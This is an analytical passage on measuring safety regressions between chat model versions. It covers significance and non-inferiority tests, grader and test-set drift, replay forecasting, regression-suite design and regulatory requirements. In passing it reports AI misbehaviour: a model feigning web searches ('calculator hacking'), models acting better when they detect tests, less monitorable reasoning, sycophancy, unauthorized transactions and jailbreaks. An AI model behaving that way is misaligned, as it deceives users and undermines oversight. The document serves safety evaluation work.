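and OpenAI did not mark the change as significant. Five flips in one direction would give 0.0625, and six would give 0.031. So the score has to fall by at least six conversations, or 11 points, before the test can call it significant at the usual 5% level. If some flips go the other way, the fall has to be larger still.

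The same reasoning suggests that the May card included 128 gore conversations, of which GPT-5.3 Instant failed 17 and GPT-5.5 Instant failed 38. Even if the two models failed entirely different conversations, which is the case least favorable to finding a difference, the p-value would be about 0.006. This regression is therefore very hard to attribute to chance, even without seeing the individual results.

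Extremism is less clear, but its score also fell in an earlier comparison than the one in May. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers the Thinking model released two weeks earlier, reports a drop from 1.000 for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.925. That would be four failures out of 53, with a p-value of 0.125. Neither result is significant alone, but combined they give seven flips from pass to fail and none the other way, with a p-value of 0.016. I wouldn't treat this as a finding, because the two comparisons probably used the same conversations, the two models may share much of their training, and it is easy to pick out a pattern like this after seeing the scores. It would justify running a few hundred more extremism prompts.

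### "Not significant" does not mean "no worse"

OpenAI described GPT-5.5 Instant as "comparable (i.e., not statistically significantly different)" to its predecessor in six of eight categories. But a test on 53 conversations will usually find no significant difference, whether or not there is one. Suppose a new model fails 10% of the extremism prompts that the old one handled, and fixes none of the old one's failures. The chance of seeing the six or more new failures needed for significance is 44%, so this test would miss a ten-point regression more often than it detected one.

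A non-inferiority test turns the question around. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest loss that would be acceptable. The starting assumption is then that the new model is worse by at least that much, and the data have to rule it out. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, put the two approaches side by side. Let D̂ be the measured change in score, σ its standard error, z a constant set by the confidence level, and ε the margin. Then a release passes if

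$$\text{no detected harm:}\quad \hat D + z\sigma \ge -\varepsilon,$$
$$\text{non-inferiority:}\quad \hat D - z\sigma \ge -\varepsilon.$$

The two rules differ only in the sign in front of zσ. A noisier test makes release easier under the first rule and harder under the second, so under the first, a developer could improve a model's chances of release by testing it on fewer prompts.

In one of their examples, the model's true loss is 20 points, the margin is 5 and the standard error is 10. The first rule would release this model 56% of the time and the second less than 0.1% of the time. In a simulation with 32 slices, the first rule released a harmful model in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a non-inferiority test. The 20-point example is the better argument against the first rule, because the "harmful" model in the simulation had lost 2.2 points on one slice when the margin was 2.0,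 and a rule that lets through a loss of 2.2 points isn't necessarily a bad one.

A non-inferiority test on the 53 extremism conversations (an inferred count) is much less reassuring than the word "comparable" suggests. With three failures out of 53, the test can't rule out, at the 95% level, that the new model fails up to 14% of the prompts the old one would have handled. Even if both models scored perfectly, a loss of 5.5 points would remain possible, so the new model would still fail the test with a 5-point margin.

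The number of prompts needed depends on how often outcomes flip. If the two versions are equally safe and a share f of the outcomes flips between them, the number needed for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 f}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With a tenth of the outcomes flipping, a 5-point margin takes about 250 prompts and a 2-point margin about 1,550.

The conclusion then depends on the margin, which someone has to choose before seeing the results. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of claims that compressed models are no worse than the originals, had to add a rule partway through that a number counts as a margin only if the developer could have written it down before running the test. Otherwise a developer could always pass, for example by measuring a loss of 1.8 points and then calling anything under 2 negligible.

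There is no standard margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points because that was about the smallest loss its 2,000 test items could rule out, and recommends a smaller margin where mistakes have serious consequences. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses 3 points on 542 programming tasks, and two of its comparisons just missed the 5% threshold at p = 0.051. Both margins are for accuracy. It is not obvious how many extra dangerous replies about self-harm would be acceptable, and I suspect this is partly why developers prefer to report significance.

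### Testing many categories at once

A release report with more categories will have more false alarms. If a new model is exactly as safe as the old one and a developer runs eight independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one of them shows a significant change is

$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 34\%.$$

The true figure is probably lower, because real categories aren't fully independent and exact tests on small samples are stricter than their nominal level. But the May card also includes four image tests and three simulated-conversation tests, which raise the figure.

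The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With eight categories, each result needs a p-value of at most 0.00625. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next smallest with 0.05/7 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

Both corrections make real regressions easier to miss. On a slice of 53, Bonferroni raises the minimum for significance from six one-way flips to nine, or 17 points. The chance of detecting the ten-point regression described above drops from 44% to 8%. A developer who wants to avoid false alarms might accept that, but someone who relies on the model not to help extremists probably wouldn't, and could reasonably prefer the uncorrected tests even with a few false alarms. The May card doesn't mention a correction, so its two asterisks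 probably mark uncorrected results. The gore result would remain significant after correction under almost any arrangement of the flips.

Non-inferiority tests don't need the correction for multiple comparisons, as Zhang and colleagues explain. Suppose a developer releases a model only if every category passes. If one category is worse by more than the margin, the model will be released only if that category passes by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other categories there are. But a good model with a 90% chance of passing each of eight independent categories will pass all of them only 43% of the time.

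By contrast, correcting the usual significance tests for the number of slices makes a bad release more likely. In the simulation above, the "no detected harm" rule passed the harmful model 92.7% of the time with one slice and 99.7% with 32, because each added slice increased the evidence needed to call any change a regression.

Kübler and colleagues propose a "max drop" test that combines categories without averaging away a drop in one of them. It takes the task where the flips lean most heavily toward failure, then simulates how uneven the worst task would typically be if the two models were equally good. For one compressed Llama model, overall accuracy fell by 0.11 points. A test that pooled all the questions showed no significant difference (p = 0.21), while the max drop test gave p = 0.014. The loss may be real and confined to one task, but the researchers tested 17 variants in three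 ways each, so an occasional false alarm would not be surprising.

### When the test itself changes

All of these methods assume that both versions were given the same test. OpenAI reruns older models for each card, so comparisons within a card are reasonable. The reruns also let readers follow one model through several cards to see how much the tests change. The table shows results for GPT-5.3 Instant, which OpenAI released in March 2026.

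| Category | March card | May card | August card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 0.926 | 0.925 | 0.901 |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 0.921 | 0.927 | 0.934 |
| Extremism | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.868 | 0.904 | 1.000 |
| Self-harm | 0.895 | 0.884 | 0.846 |
| Graphic violence, later "gore" | 0.781 | 0.867 | 0.812 |
| Sexual content | 0.866 | 0.857 | 0.888 |
| Self-harm (simulated) | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.816 |

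Between May and August, the model's extremism score fell from 1.000 to 0.943. In the May card, GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.3 Instant by exactly the same amount, but this time the drop occurred without a new model. The hate score rose by 13 points over the five months, and the score on simulated self-harm conversations fell by 11 points between May and August. Someone comparing a new model's score in one card with an old model's score in another could easily mistake changes of this size for a regression or an improvement.

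A change of test can reverse the direction of a result. In the March card, GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on graphic violence, scoring 0.781 against 0.852. In the May card, it did better than GPT-5.2 Instant on gore, scoring 0.867 against 0.766. OpenAI renamed its "violence" category "gore" in May but says that only the name changed, so the new label can't account for the difference.

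Chance might account for some of the reversal, since OpenAI had described the March fall as having low statistical significance. Suppose each test had about 128 conversations and a quarter of the outcomes flipped between versions. The standard error would then be about 4.4 points for each change and about 6.3 points for the gap between two independent changes. The actual gap is 17 points. Because this is the most striking reversal in the cards, it is more likely to be partly luck, but differences in the conversations, the grader or the model versions seem more likely to explain most of it.

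In the nonviolent illicit category, the score of GPT-5.1 Instant, the oldest model, rose 25 points from March to May. GPT-5.2 Instant rose from 0.832 to 0.947, and GPT-5.3 Instant barely moved. About 70% of the failures disappeared for the two older models, but only 8% for GPT-5.3 Instant. A grader that had become uniformly more lenient would have passed a similar share of each model's failures. Either the new grader accepts a previously failed kind of answer that the older models gave more often, or OpenAI replaced many of the conversations they had failed.

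The models may have changed as well. OpenAI retests the "latest versions" of older models, and the health results in the same cards show that GPT-5.3 Instant's average HealthBench answer fell from 2,140 characters in March to 1,724 in May, while GPT-5.2 Instant's stayed at around 2,100. OpenAI had updated its implementation of HealthBench by then, but a new grader doesn't make answers shorter, and a new way of counting length should have affected both models. OpenAI may have changed GPT-5.3 Instant or the settings it used for the test.

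Merging categories also makes versions harder to compare. In May, OpenAI combined "hate" and "harassment" into one test because the two overlapped. The merged score can't be compared directly with earlier scores for either category, and it could hide a regression in one of them.

OpenAI's early cards noted only that values "may vary slightly", but in August it warned readers that they should generally not compare scores in earlier cards with the new ones. The August warning is the better guide, because a 25-point change is not slight.

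### A grader that punished translation

A comparison within one card can also be wrong if the grader misjudges something that only the new model does. In the April card, GPT-5.5's hate score was 0.868, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate text that contained disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations, so the grader had marked acceptable answers as violations.

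GPT-5.5 may have been more willing to translate than GPT-5.4, in which case the apparent regression was a drop in needless refusals. Or both models may have translated and the grader may have been inconsistent. OpenAI didn't publish a corrected score for either model, so we can't tell which explanation is right, or whether a smaller regression remains after the correction.

McNemar's test would count each wrongly graded translation as a genuine negative flip, and a larger test set with the same grader would only make the false result look more certain. Someone therefore has to read the flipped cases. They should read the positive flips too, because developers have much less reason to question a pleasing score than a disappointing one.

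From May to August, the hate score rose from 0.904 to 1.000 for GPT-5.3 Instant and from 0.827 to 1.000 for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI may have regraded or removed the translation requests, which would produce a jump like this, but the card gives no reason for the increase.

### When hard tests and live traffic disagree

OpenAI has several times reported a regression on its hard test conversations but no sign of one among real users, for example with GPT-5.6 Sol on self-harm in August. An even clearer case is GPT-5.1 Thinking, which did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking on emotional reliance in offline tests, while OpenAI found an improvement in live traffic "with high statistical confidence".

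Both results can be right. OpenAI explains that the offline conversations are close to a worst case. They are typically very long, and their earlier turns contain bad replies from past models, so they test whether the new model can recover from a poor start. Most real conversations never get to that point. OpenAI also runs the offline tests without ChatGPT's extra safeguards, which may catch some of the failures in real use.

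The other possibility is that the live test was too small to see anything. In the April card, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would potentially violate its harassment policy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% rise in that rate at the 5% level, an A/B test would need

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} \approx 140{,}000$$

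replies in each group, with p₁ = 0.00056 and p₂ = 0.00084. It would need more if replies to the same user tend to resemble each other, as they surely do.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking broke the self-harm policy in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies. Detecting a 50% rise in that rate would take about 2.1 million replies per group.

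An increase confined to the hardest conversations would be even harder to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that one live reply in 10,000 comes in a conversation as difficult as the simulated ones about self-harm, where GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. The increase would add 0.66 violations per 100,000 replies to the starting rate of 3.7, a rise of 18%. An A/B test would need about 14.5 million replies per group to detect that reliably. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its A/B tests, so "did not observe an increase" could mean that there was none or that the test had little chance of finding it. Results reported as "not significant" have the same problem, and a margin would help here too if OpenAI stated the largest increase that its live data rule out.

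Hard tests can also mispredict how violation rates change in live use. Williams and colleagues checked how well OpenAI's hard prompts had predicted changes in live violation rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The prompts got the direction right in only seven of the 13 cases where the live rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For example, GPT-5.2 failed 3.9% of the hard prompts about sexual content, down from 6.6% for GPT-5.1, but the live violation rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

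Three of the six misses were for extremism. Every model scored perfectly on the hard prompts, so the test predicted no change, while the live rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6.

The researchers' alternative is the replay method, which OpenAI later used to forecast GPT-5.6 Sol's violation rates. The new model writes fresh replies to recent real conversations. In the researchers' comparison, this method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases. It was right and the hard prompts wrong in five cases, and the reverse never happened, which gives a p-value of 0.06 on McNemar's test. Without extremism, where the hard prompts couldn't have been right, the replay method was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven. The replay method is probably better at predicting ordinary traffic, but the evidence is still limited.

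The replay method also has trouble with small changes. Across 20 categories of misbehavior, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming no change from GPT-5.2. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay setup and the real product, and they consider those differences fixable.

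Live violation rates also drift when the model hasn't changed. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, the rate varied more during a single model's time in ChatGPT than between one model and the next, although system prompt updates may explain part of this. A developer who compares this month's live rate with last month's could therefore find a regression that the new model didn't cause. An A/B test avoids this problem because both versions serve users at the same time.

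## Designing regression tests for separate categories

Software developers use regression tests to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Each test pairs an input with the correct output. Developers rerun the tests after every change, and when they fix a bug, they add a test that would have caught it. A single failed test usually means the new code has a fault, which is reason enough to hold a release until someone investigates.

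Requiring every test to pass doesn't work for a language model, because its outputs vary between runs. Suppose a model handles each of 1,000 safety prompts correctly 99.9% of the time. It would pass all 1,000 in only 37% of runs, so the test suite would usually fail even if nobody had changed the model. Correctness is also a matter of degree. A reply to someone who mentions suicide can recommend a hotline and still say something careless. Even a much safer version will almost always have some negative flips, which are prompts that the old version handled correctly and the new one doesn't.

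### Between one case and the whole set

Ma and colleagues based their argument for testing by slice on a comparison of five GPT-3.5 models that OpenAI released between March 2022 and September 2023. They treated each of the ten older-newer pairs as a possible update. The models labeled 1,000 comments from a general commenting platform and 174 GitHub discussions as toxic or non-toxic, using four prompts. Accuracy fell in 47 of the resulting 80 comparisons, and by more than five points in 33.

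Overall accuracy did not show what had changed. The update from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 raised average accuracy by 11.8 points on the comments but lowered it by 16.8 points on the GitHub discussions. The researchers suspect a new training method. A simpler possibility is that the new model had become less likely to call anything toxic. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, compared with 74 of the 174 discussions, so such a shift would raise accuracy on the comments and lower it on the discussions. A program that called every comment non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, higher than any model in the study. Separate scores for toxic and non-toxic text would reveal both a shift like this and a program that never detects toxicity.

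Regressions were also uneven among the toxic discussions. Attacks on someone's code made up 21.6% of those discussions but 33.3% of the regressions, and severe toxicity made up 54.1% of the discussions but 66.7% of the regressions. With only 74 toxic discussions, these differences are suggestive at best. The comparison was possible because an earlier team had labeled each discussion by topic and severity. Most test sets lack such labels.

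The change in accuracy also depended on the prompt. Between the March and June 2023 snapshots of gpt-3.5-turbo, accuracy on the comments fell by 9.6 points with the simplest prompt but rose by 4.1 points with a prompt that included two examples. A safety test should therefore use the system prompt that real users get.

Repeating a test helps identify noise, but it doesn't show which cases are safe from an update. Ma and colleagues ran each input 20 times and found that 63.8% of the regressions involved inputs on which the model gave the same label every time.

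### Letting software choose the slices

Slices that people define in advance can miss a weakness that cuts across them. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, form slices automatically, then try to find the ones that got worse without rerunning every test. They tried this on coding agents with 500 software issues from a public benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The method has five steps:

1. Run the old version on every issue. Record whether it succeeded, along with ten measurements of how it worked, such as the share of steps it spent on testing.
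2. Sort the issues into slices of 5 to 19. A search program starts with random groupings and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. It favors slices whose issues had the same outcome and similar measurements, and which differ clearly from other slices.
3. Run the new version on one to four issues from each slice.
4. Predict whether each slice got worse, improved or stayed the same. The prediction uses the change in the sample's failure rate and the share of the slice that the sample covers.
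5. Rank the slices, with predicted regressions at the top, so that developers can investigate those first.

The researchers tested two changes of model and two changes of prompt. Overall success rose in three of the four cases, but every change made some slices worse. For example, replacing Claude 4.5 Sonnet with Claude 4.5 Opus raised the overall success rate from 71.4% to 76.8% but made 7 of the 52 slices worse.

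Muse and colleagues scored each ranking by plotting the share of regressed slices found against the share of slices checked and measuring the area under the curve. The table shows how much larger that area was than the area for a random order. The cost columns show how much of the full test the sampling alone uses, calculated from the number of slices.

| Change | Cost, one issue per slice | Gain over random | Cost, four issues per slice | Gain over random |
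|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral → Kimi K2 | 10% | 8% | 42% | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet → Opus | 10% | 14% | 42% | 46% |
| First prompt change | 10% | 34% | 42% | 43% |
| Second prompt change | 12% | 27% | 48% | 44% |

The larger gains on the model changes came only after more than 40% of the test had run. With four issues per slice, the area under the curve was 0.58 to 0.61, compared with 0.40 to 0.45 for a random order. A random order should score about 0.5 over a complete list, so the curves probably leave out part of the range, and the comparison with random is more informative than the areas themselves.

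These results are probably optimistic. The researchers reported the best of twelve variants for each change. On the Claude update, with three issues per slice, the worst variant scored 0.37, below the 0.41 for a random order. They also removed slices until exactly half of those left had regressed, which made regressions much more common than they had originally been in three of the four changes. And they counted a slice as regressed if it had even one more failure than before, which could easily happen by chance.

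On average, more than 97% of the issues in a slice had the same outcome, compared with 74% to 84% for standard clustering methods. But the search program used those outcomes to form the slices, so the figure doesn't show that issues in a slice will still share an outcome after an update.

Skipping tests saves less money for a chat model, because a chat reply costs far less than a coding agent's attempt at a software issue. The measurements would also have to change, since a chatbot doesn't edit files or run tests. A developer can't responsibly skip the self-harm tests just because a program ranked them low. A ranking like this is more useful for finding unexpected weak spots after the developer has tested every named category.

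### Keeping old failures in a frozen suite

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) instead proposes a fixed set of test cases that people choose by hand. It is meant for companies that build products such as clinical research software on a model that someone else updates. The set combines the most important cases from tests of accuracy, forbidden advice, privacy and bias with failures that the company has already seen.

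The suite runs automatically when the company changes the model, the prompt templates or the way the product searches documents, and after major updates to the documents. The tests check the new answers for broken constraints, such as a new factual error, a weaker refusal or a leak of a fictitious patient's details that testers had planted in the data. The wording can differ from the old answers.

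Some new cases come from red teaming, in which testers look for attacks that work and turn some of them into repeatable tests. Zhou also recommends adding new prompts periodically because a fixed set becomes stale. "Frozen" is therefore best understood to mean that two versions being compared must be tested on the same set, even if the next release gets a larger one.

Zhou suggests matching the amount of testing to the size of the change. A new model provider might require the full suite and more red teaming, while a minor prompt edit might need only part of the suite. Running only part of the suite is risky even for a minor edit. Anthropic's cap on answer length in Claude Code was a small addition to the system prompt, and the company found the harm only when it ran a broader set of tests.

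Another weak point is the suggestion that automatic checks could recognize refusals by their wording, because an update can change that wording. The framework also sets no numerical thresholds, and Zhou acknowledges that nobody has yet tested it across several organizations.

### Replaying real conversations

Hand-picked cases cover only the problems that someone has seen or imagined. To forecast violation rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used a replay method that takes its cases from real use. The new model replies to a random sample of recent ChatGPT messages, each with the conversation that led up to it, and a grader counts the violations in each category. Williams and colleagues also describe an automated audit that searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior before the count, so that the grader can track those too. After release, the same grader scores real traffic to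 show how accurate the forecast was.

Ordinary test suites lack the audit. Williams and colleagues found that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behavior was fairly common. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though a few were much further off. The company doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

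Models also rarely recognize a replayed conversation as a test, which is an advantage because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and at least 98.9% of traditional tests.

However, the study left out users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, along with Temporary Chats, business accounts, the API and conversations with attached files. A regression confined to questions about uploaded documents would therefore go unnoticed.

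Replayed conversations also contain earlier replies from the old model, so they can't show how the new model's own mistakes build up over a long conversation. Simulating several turns in preliminary experiments did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. Users may also start asking for different things once a more capable model is available.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations to measure how much of the forecast error came from differences between the replay setup and the real product. They then compared the violation rates in the replays with the model's real rates. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference in the rates had to come from the setup. Without the setup differences, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

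In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI warned that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. In one forecast, GPT-5.5 made up facts more often, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had produced false positives, possibly more for one model than the other.

A developer can reduce some of these biases by having both versions replay the same conversations, since errors that affect both equally will cancel out. OpenAI did this with internal coding sessions and estimated that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking in several categories, almost always in minor ways. It then grouped the flagged sessions by what the user wanted and what the model did wrong, and found that much of the difference came from particular habits, such as making changes when the user had only asked a question.

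Outside researchers can use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, with each of three GPT-5 models. Predictions from these replays were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but too unreliable for judging a single category. In a separate post about the experiment, OpenAI points out that people who volunteer their chats may leave out the more sensitive ones.

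Random sampling is especially likely to miss violations in small slices. If a language accounts for 0.1% of messages and a violation occurs in 0.05% of replies in that language, a random sample of 300,000 messages would contain about 300 in that language, with an expected 0.15 violations. The developer would have to sample that language more heavily or write test cases for it.

### Ten thousand cases and how to spend them

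Take an invented chat model that a developer wants to test for five harms in ten languages, with 200 cases for each combination:

$$5 \times 10 \times 200 = 10{,}000 \text{ cases}.$$

Adding two input types, two age groups and two conversation lengths would multiply the number of cases by eight, to 80,000. Running each case five times on both versions would produce 800,000 replies to grade. Computers can handle that volume, but people have to write the cases and check at least some of the grades, in ten languages.

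Reporting only one score per harm and one per language requires far fewer cases than scoring every combination of the two, but it can make a serious regression in one combination look small. Suppose a test covers five harms and ten languages, with the same number of cases for each combination, and the new model does ten points worse on self-harm in Swahili and the same everywhere else. The Swahili score falls by only two points, the self-harm score by one point and the overall score by 0.2.

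The developer therefore has to decide which combinations should get a full set of 200 test cases, which is enough to rule out a loss of about 5.6 points if a tenth of the outcomes flip between versions. The most important considerations seem to be how much damage one bad answer can do, how many people are likely to encounter it, and whether the model has got worse on that combination before. Traffic alone would be a poor guide, because it would give the fewest cases to the languages where a regression is already hardest to notice.

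Here is one way to divide the same 10,000 cases. The rows for images, younger users and long conversations use only the most common language.

| Part of the suite | Combinations | Cases in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and violent wrongdoing, all ten languages | 20 | 200 | 4,000 |
| Hate, extremism and sexual content, three most common languages | 9 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Hate, extremism and sexual content, seven other languages | 21 | 50 | 1,050 |
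| Prompts with images, all five harms | 5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Users under 18, all five harms | 5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Long conversations, all five harms | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| Harmless prompts that look risky, all ten languages | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Past failures | – | – | 150 |

This plan would miss a regression that affects only images with Hindi text, and 50 cases can reveal only a large regression. But it covers all five kinds of slice with the effort of testing two, and the harmless prompts would show whether a higher safety score came from the model refusing more prompts of every kind.

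The developer could save grading time with a screening round, much as Muse and colleagues do. Running 40 cases for each of the 50 combinations in the original grid would take 2,000 cases. The 20 combinations with the worst changes would then get their remaining 160 cases each, for a total of 5,200. If a tenth of outcomes flip at random and one combination has lost ten points, it would make the top 20 about nine times in ten. The final comparison should use only the 160 new cases, because the screening round also selects combinations that only looked worse by chance.

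### Writing and running the suite

About half the cases in each language could be translations of the same prompts, so that results can be compared across languages. Native speakers should write the rest, since translated English prompts miss local slang and local ways of asking for something dangerous. Native speakers also need to check a sample of the grades, including answers the grader passed.

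To compare age groups, testers can ask the same question once as an adult and once as a 15-year-old, and apply separate standards if the developer's policy differs by age. To test the effect of conversation length, they can make the same request in the first message and again after 40 messages. Simulated users can supplement these fixed conversations.

A test case for a past failure should stay in the suite permanently, even after several versions have passed it. Some failures are intermittent, so these cases need more runs than the others. If a model gives a dangerous answer one time in ten, a single run will miss it 90% of the time, while ten runs will catch it 65% of the time. The developer should report results on past failures separately from the category scores, because these cases favor the new model.

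For the other cases, five runs per version would be reasonable. A suite of 10,000 cases would then produce 100,000 replies across two versions, but the sample size for significance testing is still 10,000, because the developer learns little about other prompts from five replies to the same one.

Developers who can see the test cases may tune the model to them, even unintentionally. Before each release, people outside the development team should replace perhaps a quarter of the cases and keep the new ones hidden. They should write the new cases without looking at either version's answers, so that the cases don't favor one version. Both versions are then tested on the old and new cases. If the score rises by six points on the old cases but only one point on the new ones, much of the apparent improvement probably comes from tuning to the old cases. After the release, the hidden cases can be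 added to the visible ones.

The developer should run both versions of the model on the same day with the same settings, and the same grader should score all the replies without being told which version wrote them. Reusing the old model's published score isn't good enough, because the test may have changed since. If the developer improves the grader or changes the policy, both versions need new scores.

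An update often changes both the model and the system prompt. The developer should then test the old model with the old prompt and the new model with the new prompt, since those are the combinations users had before and will have afterward. Also testing the new model with the old prompt would help show which change caused a regression.

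## What happens when one category gets worse

A developer that finds a regression before release can block the new version, retrain it, add a filter, limit who gets it, or release it and disclose the problem. After release, the developer can also roll back to the old version. Most publicly documented regressions are ones that developers accepted, partly because unreleased models rarely get system cards.

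### Six responses

| Response | Documented example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block | OpenAI paused internal work with GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet its new safeguards | Users keep the old model, which may be worse in other ways |
| Retrain | OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant twice after its gore and sexual content scores fell | The repair can harm another category |
| Add a filter | OpenAI relied on ChatGPT's safeguards against sexual content when it released GPT-5.3 Instant | Software that calls the model directly may not have the filter |
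| Restrict | OpenAI began offering Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a limited set of organizations | The developer has to know which users are risky |
| Release and disclose | OpenAI released Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor | Users bear the loss |
| Roll back | OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update | Users have already met the problem |

The block in the first row applied to internal use, and OpenAI imposed it because of Astra's hacking ability rather than a falling score.

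The Astra card reports a test of a fix that leaves the model's weights unchanged. OpenAI tested models on office tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions about when to get the user's approval. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's overall rate of bad outcomes fell from 3.4% to 3.0%, but its data exfiltration rate rose from 4.3% to 4.5% and its service disruption rate from 0.0% to 0.3%. Those increases may be noise, but a developer that adds a fix should still rerun the category tests with the fix in place.

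Restricting access works best when the danger comes from a few malicious people. Astra has a stricter refusal setting that OpenAI can apply to accounts it considers high risk without making the model less useful to everyone else. This approach doesn't help much with self-harm, where the people at risk are ordinary users whom the developer can't easily identify in advance.

A staged release starts with a small group and expands, which limits how many people a bad update reaches. But a rare failure may not show up in a small group, and the developer can miss a failure it isn't measuring. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update was in effect a first stage, and its good results helped persuade the company to continue. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that OpenAI released the update too early, despite known issues and its own rule against sycophancy.

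OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o without destabilizing the service. A developer can roll back faster by keeping the old version ready to run and deciding before release which results would trigger a rollback.

### What developers say will stop a release

OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode, to block a launch over bad behavior even without precise measurements, leaves the decision to judgment.

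With Astra, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before employees can use it widely as a coding agent. It also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and found "no material regressions". The old cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on a public benchmark, and neither did systematic variations on them. But a search for new methods found working jailbreaks, and OpenAI added protections against them.

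These reruns are the closest thing in OpenAI's cards to a software regression suite. But the company doesn't define "material" or say how many old jailbreaks it tested. Resisting old attacks is also limited evidence of safety, as the tests of Gemma 3 showed.

OpenAI publishes numerical limits for dangerous abilities. For example, Astra scored 55.78% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, where the limit is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. It exceeded the limits on three of four such tests, so OpenAI treats it as highly capable in biology and applies stronger safeguards. The cards give no such limits for disallowed content, so a gore score of 0.70 doesn't count as a pass or a failure.

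OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on safeguards against severe risks, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI also promises not to accept a further decline in monitorability "beyond a limit", which it hasn't published, unless it finds new ways to show that the model's alignment holds up in unfamiliar situations.

Anthropic and Google have frameworks for severe risks that are similar to OpenAI's. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework alongside OpenAI's framework in a comparison of company policies from November 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies had such a framework by then, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. The frameworks describe the tests and safeguards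 that developers intend to add as their models become more capable. A new Claude or Gemini model that handled self-harm worse but had no new abilities would probably not trigger them.

Child safety is the only content category with its own launch requirement in Google's model cards, and the cards don't include the numerical thresholds. None of the three companies appears to publish limits on how much worse a new version can perform in each harm category or language.

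### What the law requires

The EU comes closest to requiring a comparison with the previous version. Companies can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which are among the most capable.

A company that signs the code must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that describes how risks differ between versions and how test scores compare across them. It must also complete a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing any change that would materially undermine its case for the model's safety. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers the chapter far more demanding than current industry practice. Under the code's separate Transparency chapter, the European Commission (2025)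 also expects companies to update a model's documentation for new versions and keep the old documentation.

Signatories have to compare versions, but the code doesn't forbid a lower score. A signatory may proceed if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin it chooses and justifies. If it judges them unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

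The code also leaves out much of what a system card covers. Companies must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Public mental health, hateful content and child sexual abuse material are on a longer list of examples that companies consider when looking for other systemic risks. A lower self-harm score might therefore have no consequences under the code if the company hasn't identified a systemic risk to mental health.

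One optional provision resembles a no-regression rule. A company has fewer duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which doesn't have to be its predecessor. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on any relevant benchmark of dangerous abilities, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain in ability that doesn't materially raise the risk. The company must also not know of any change in the model's behavior or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

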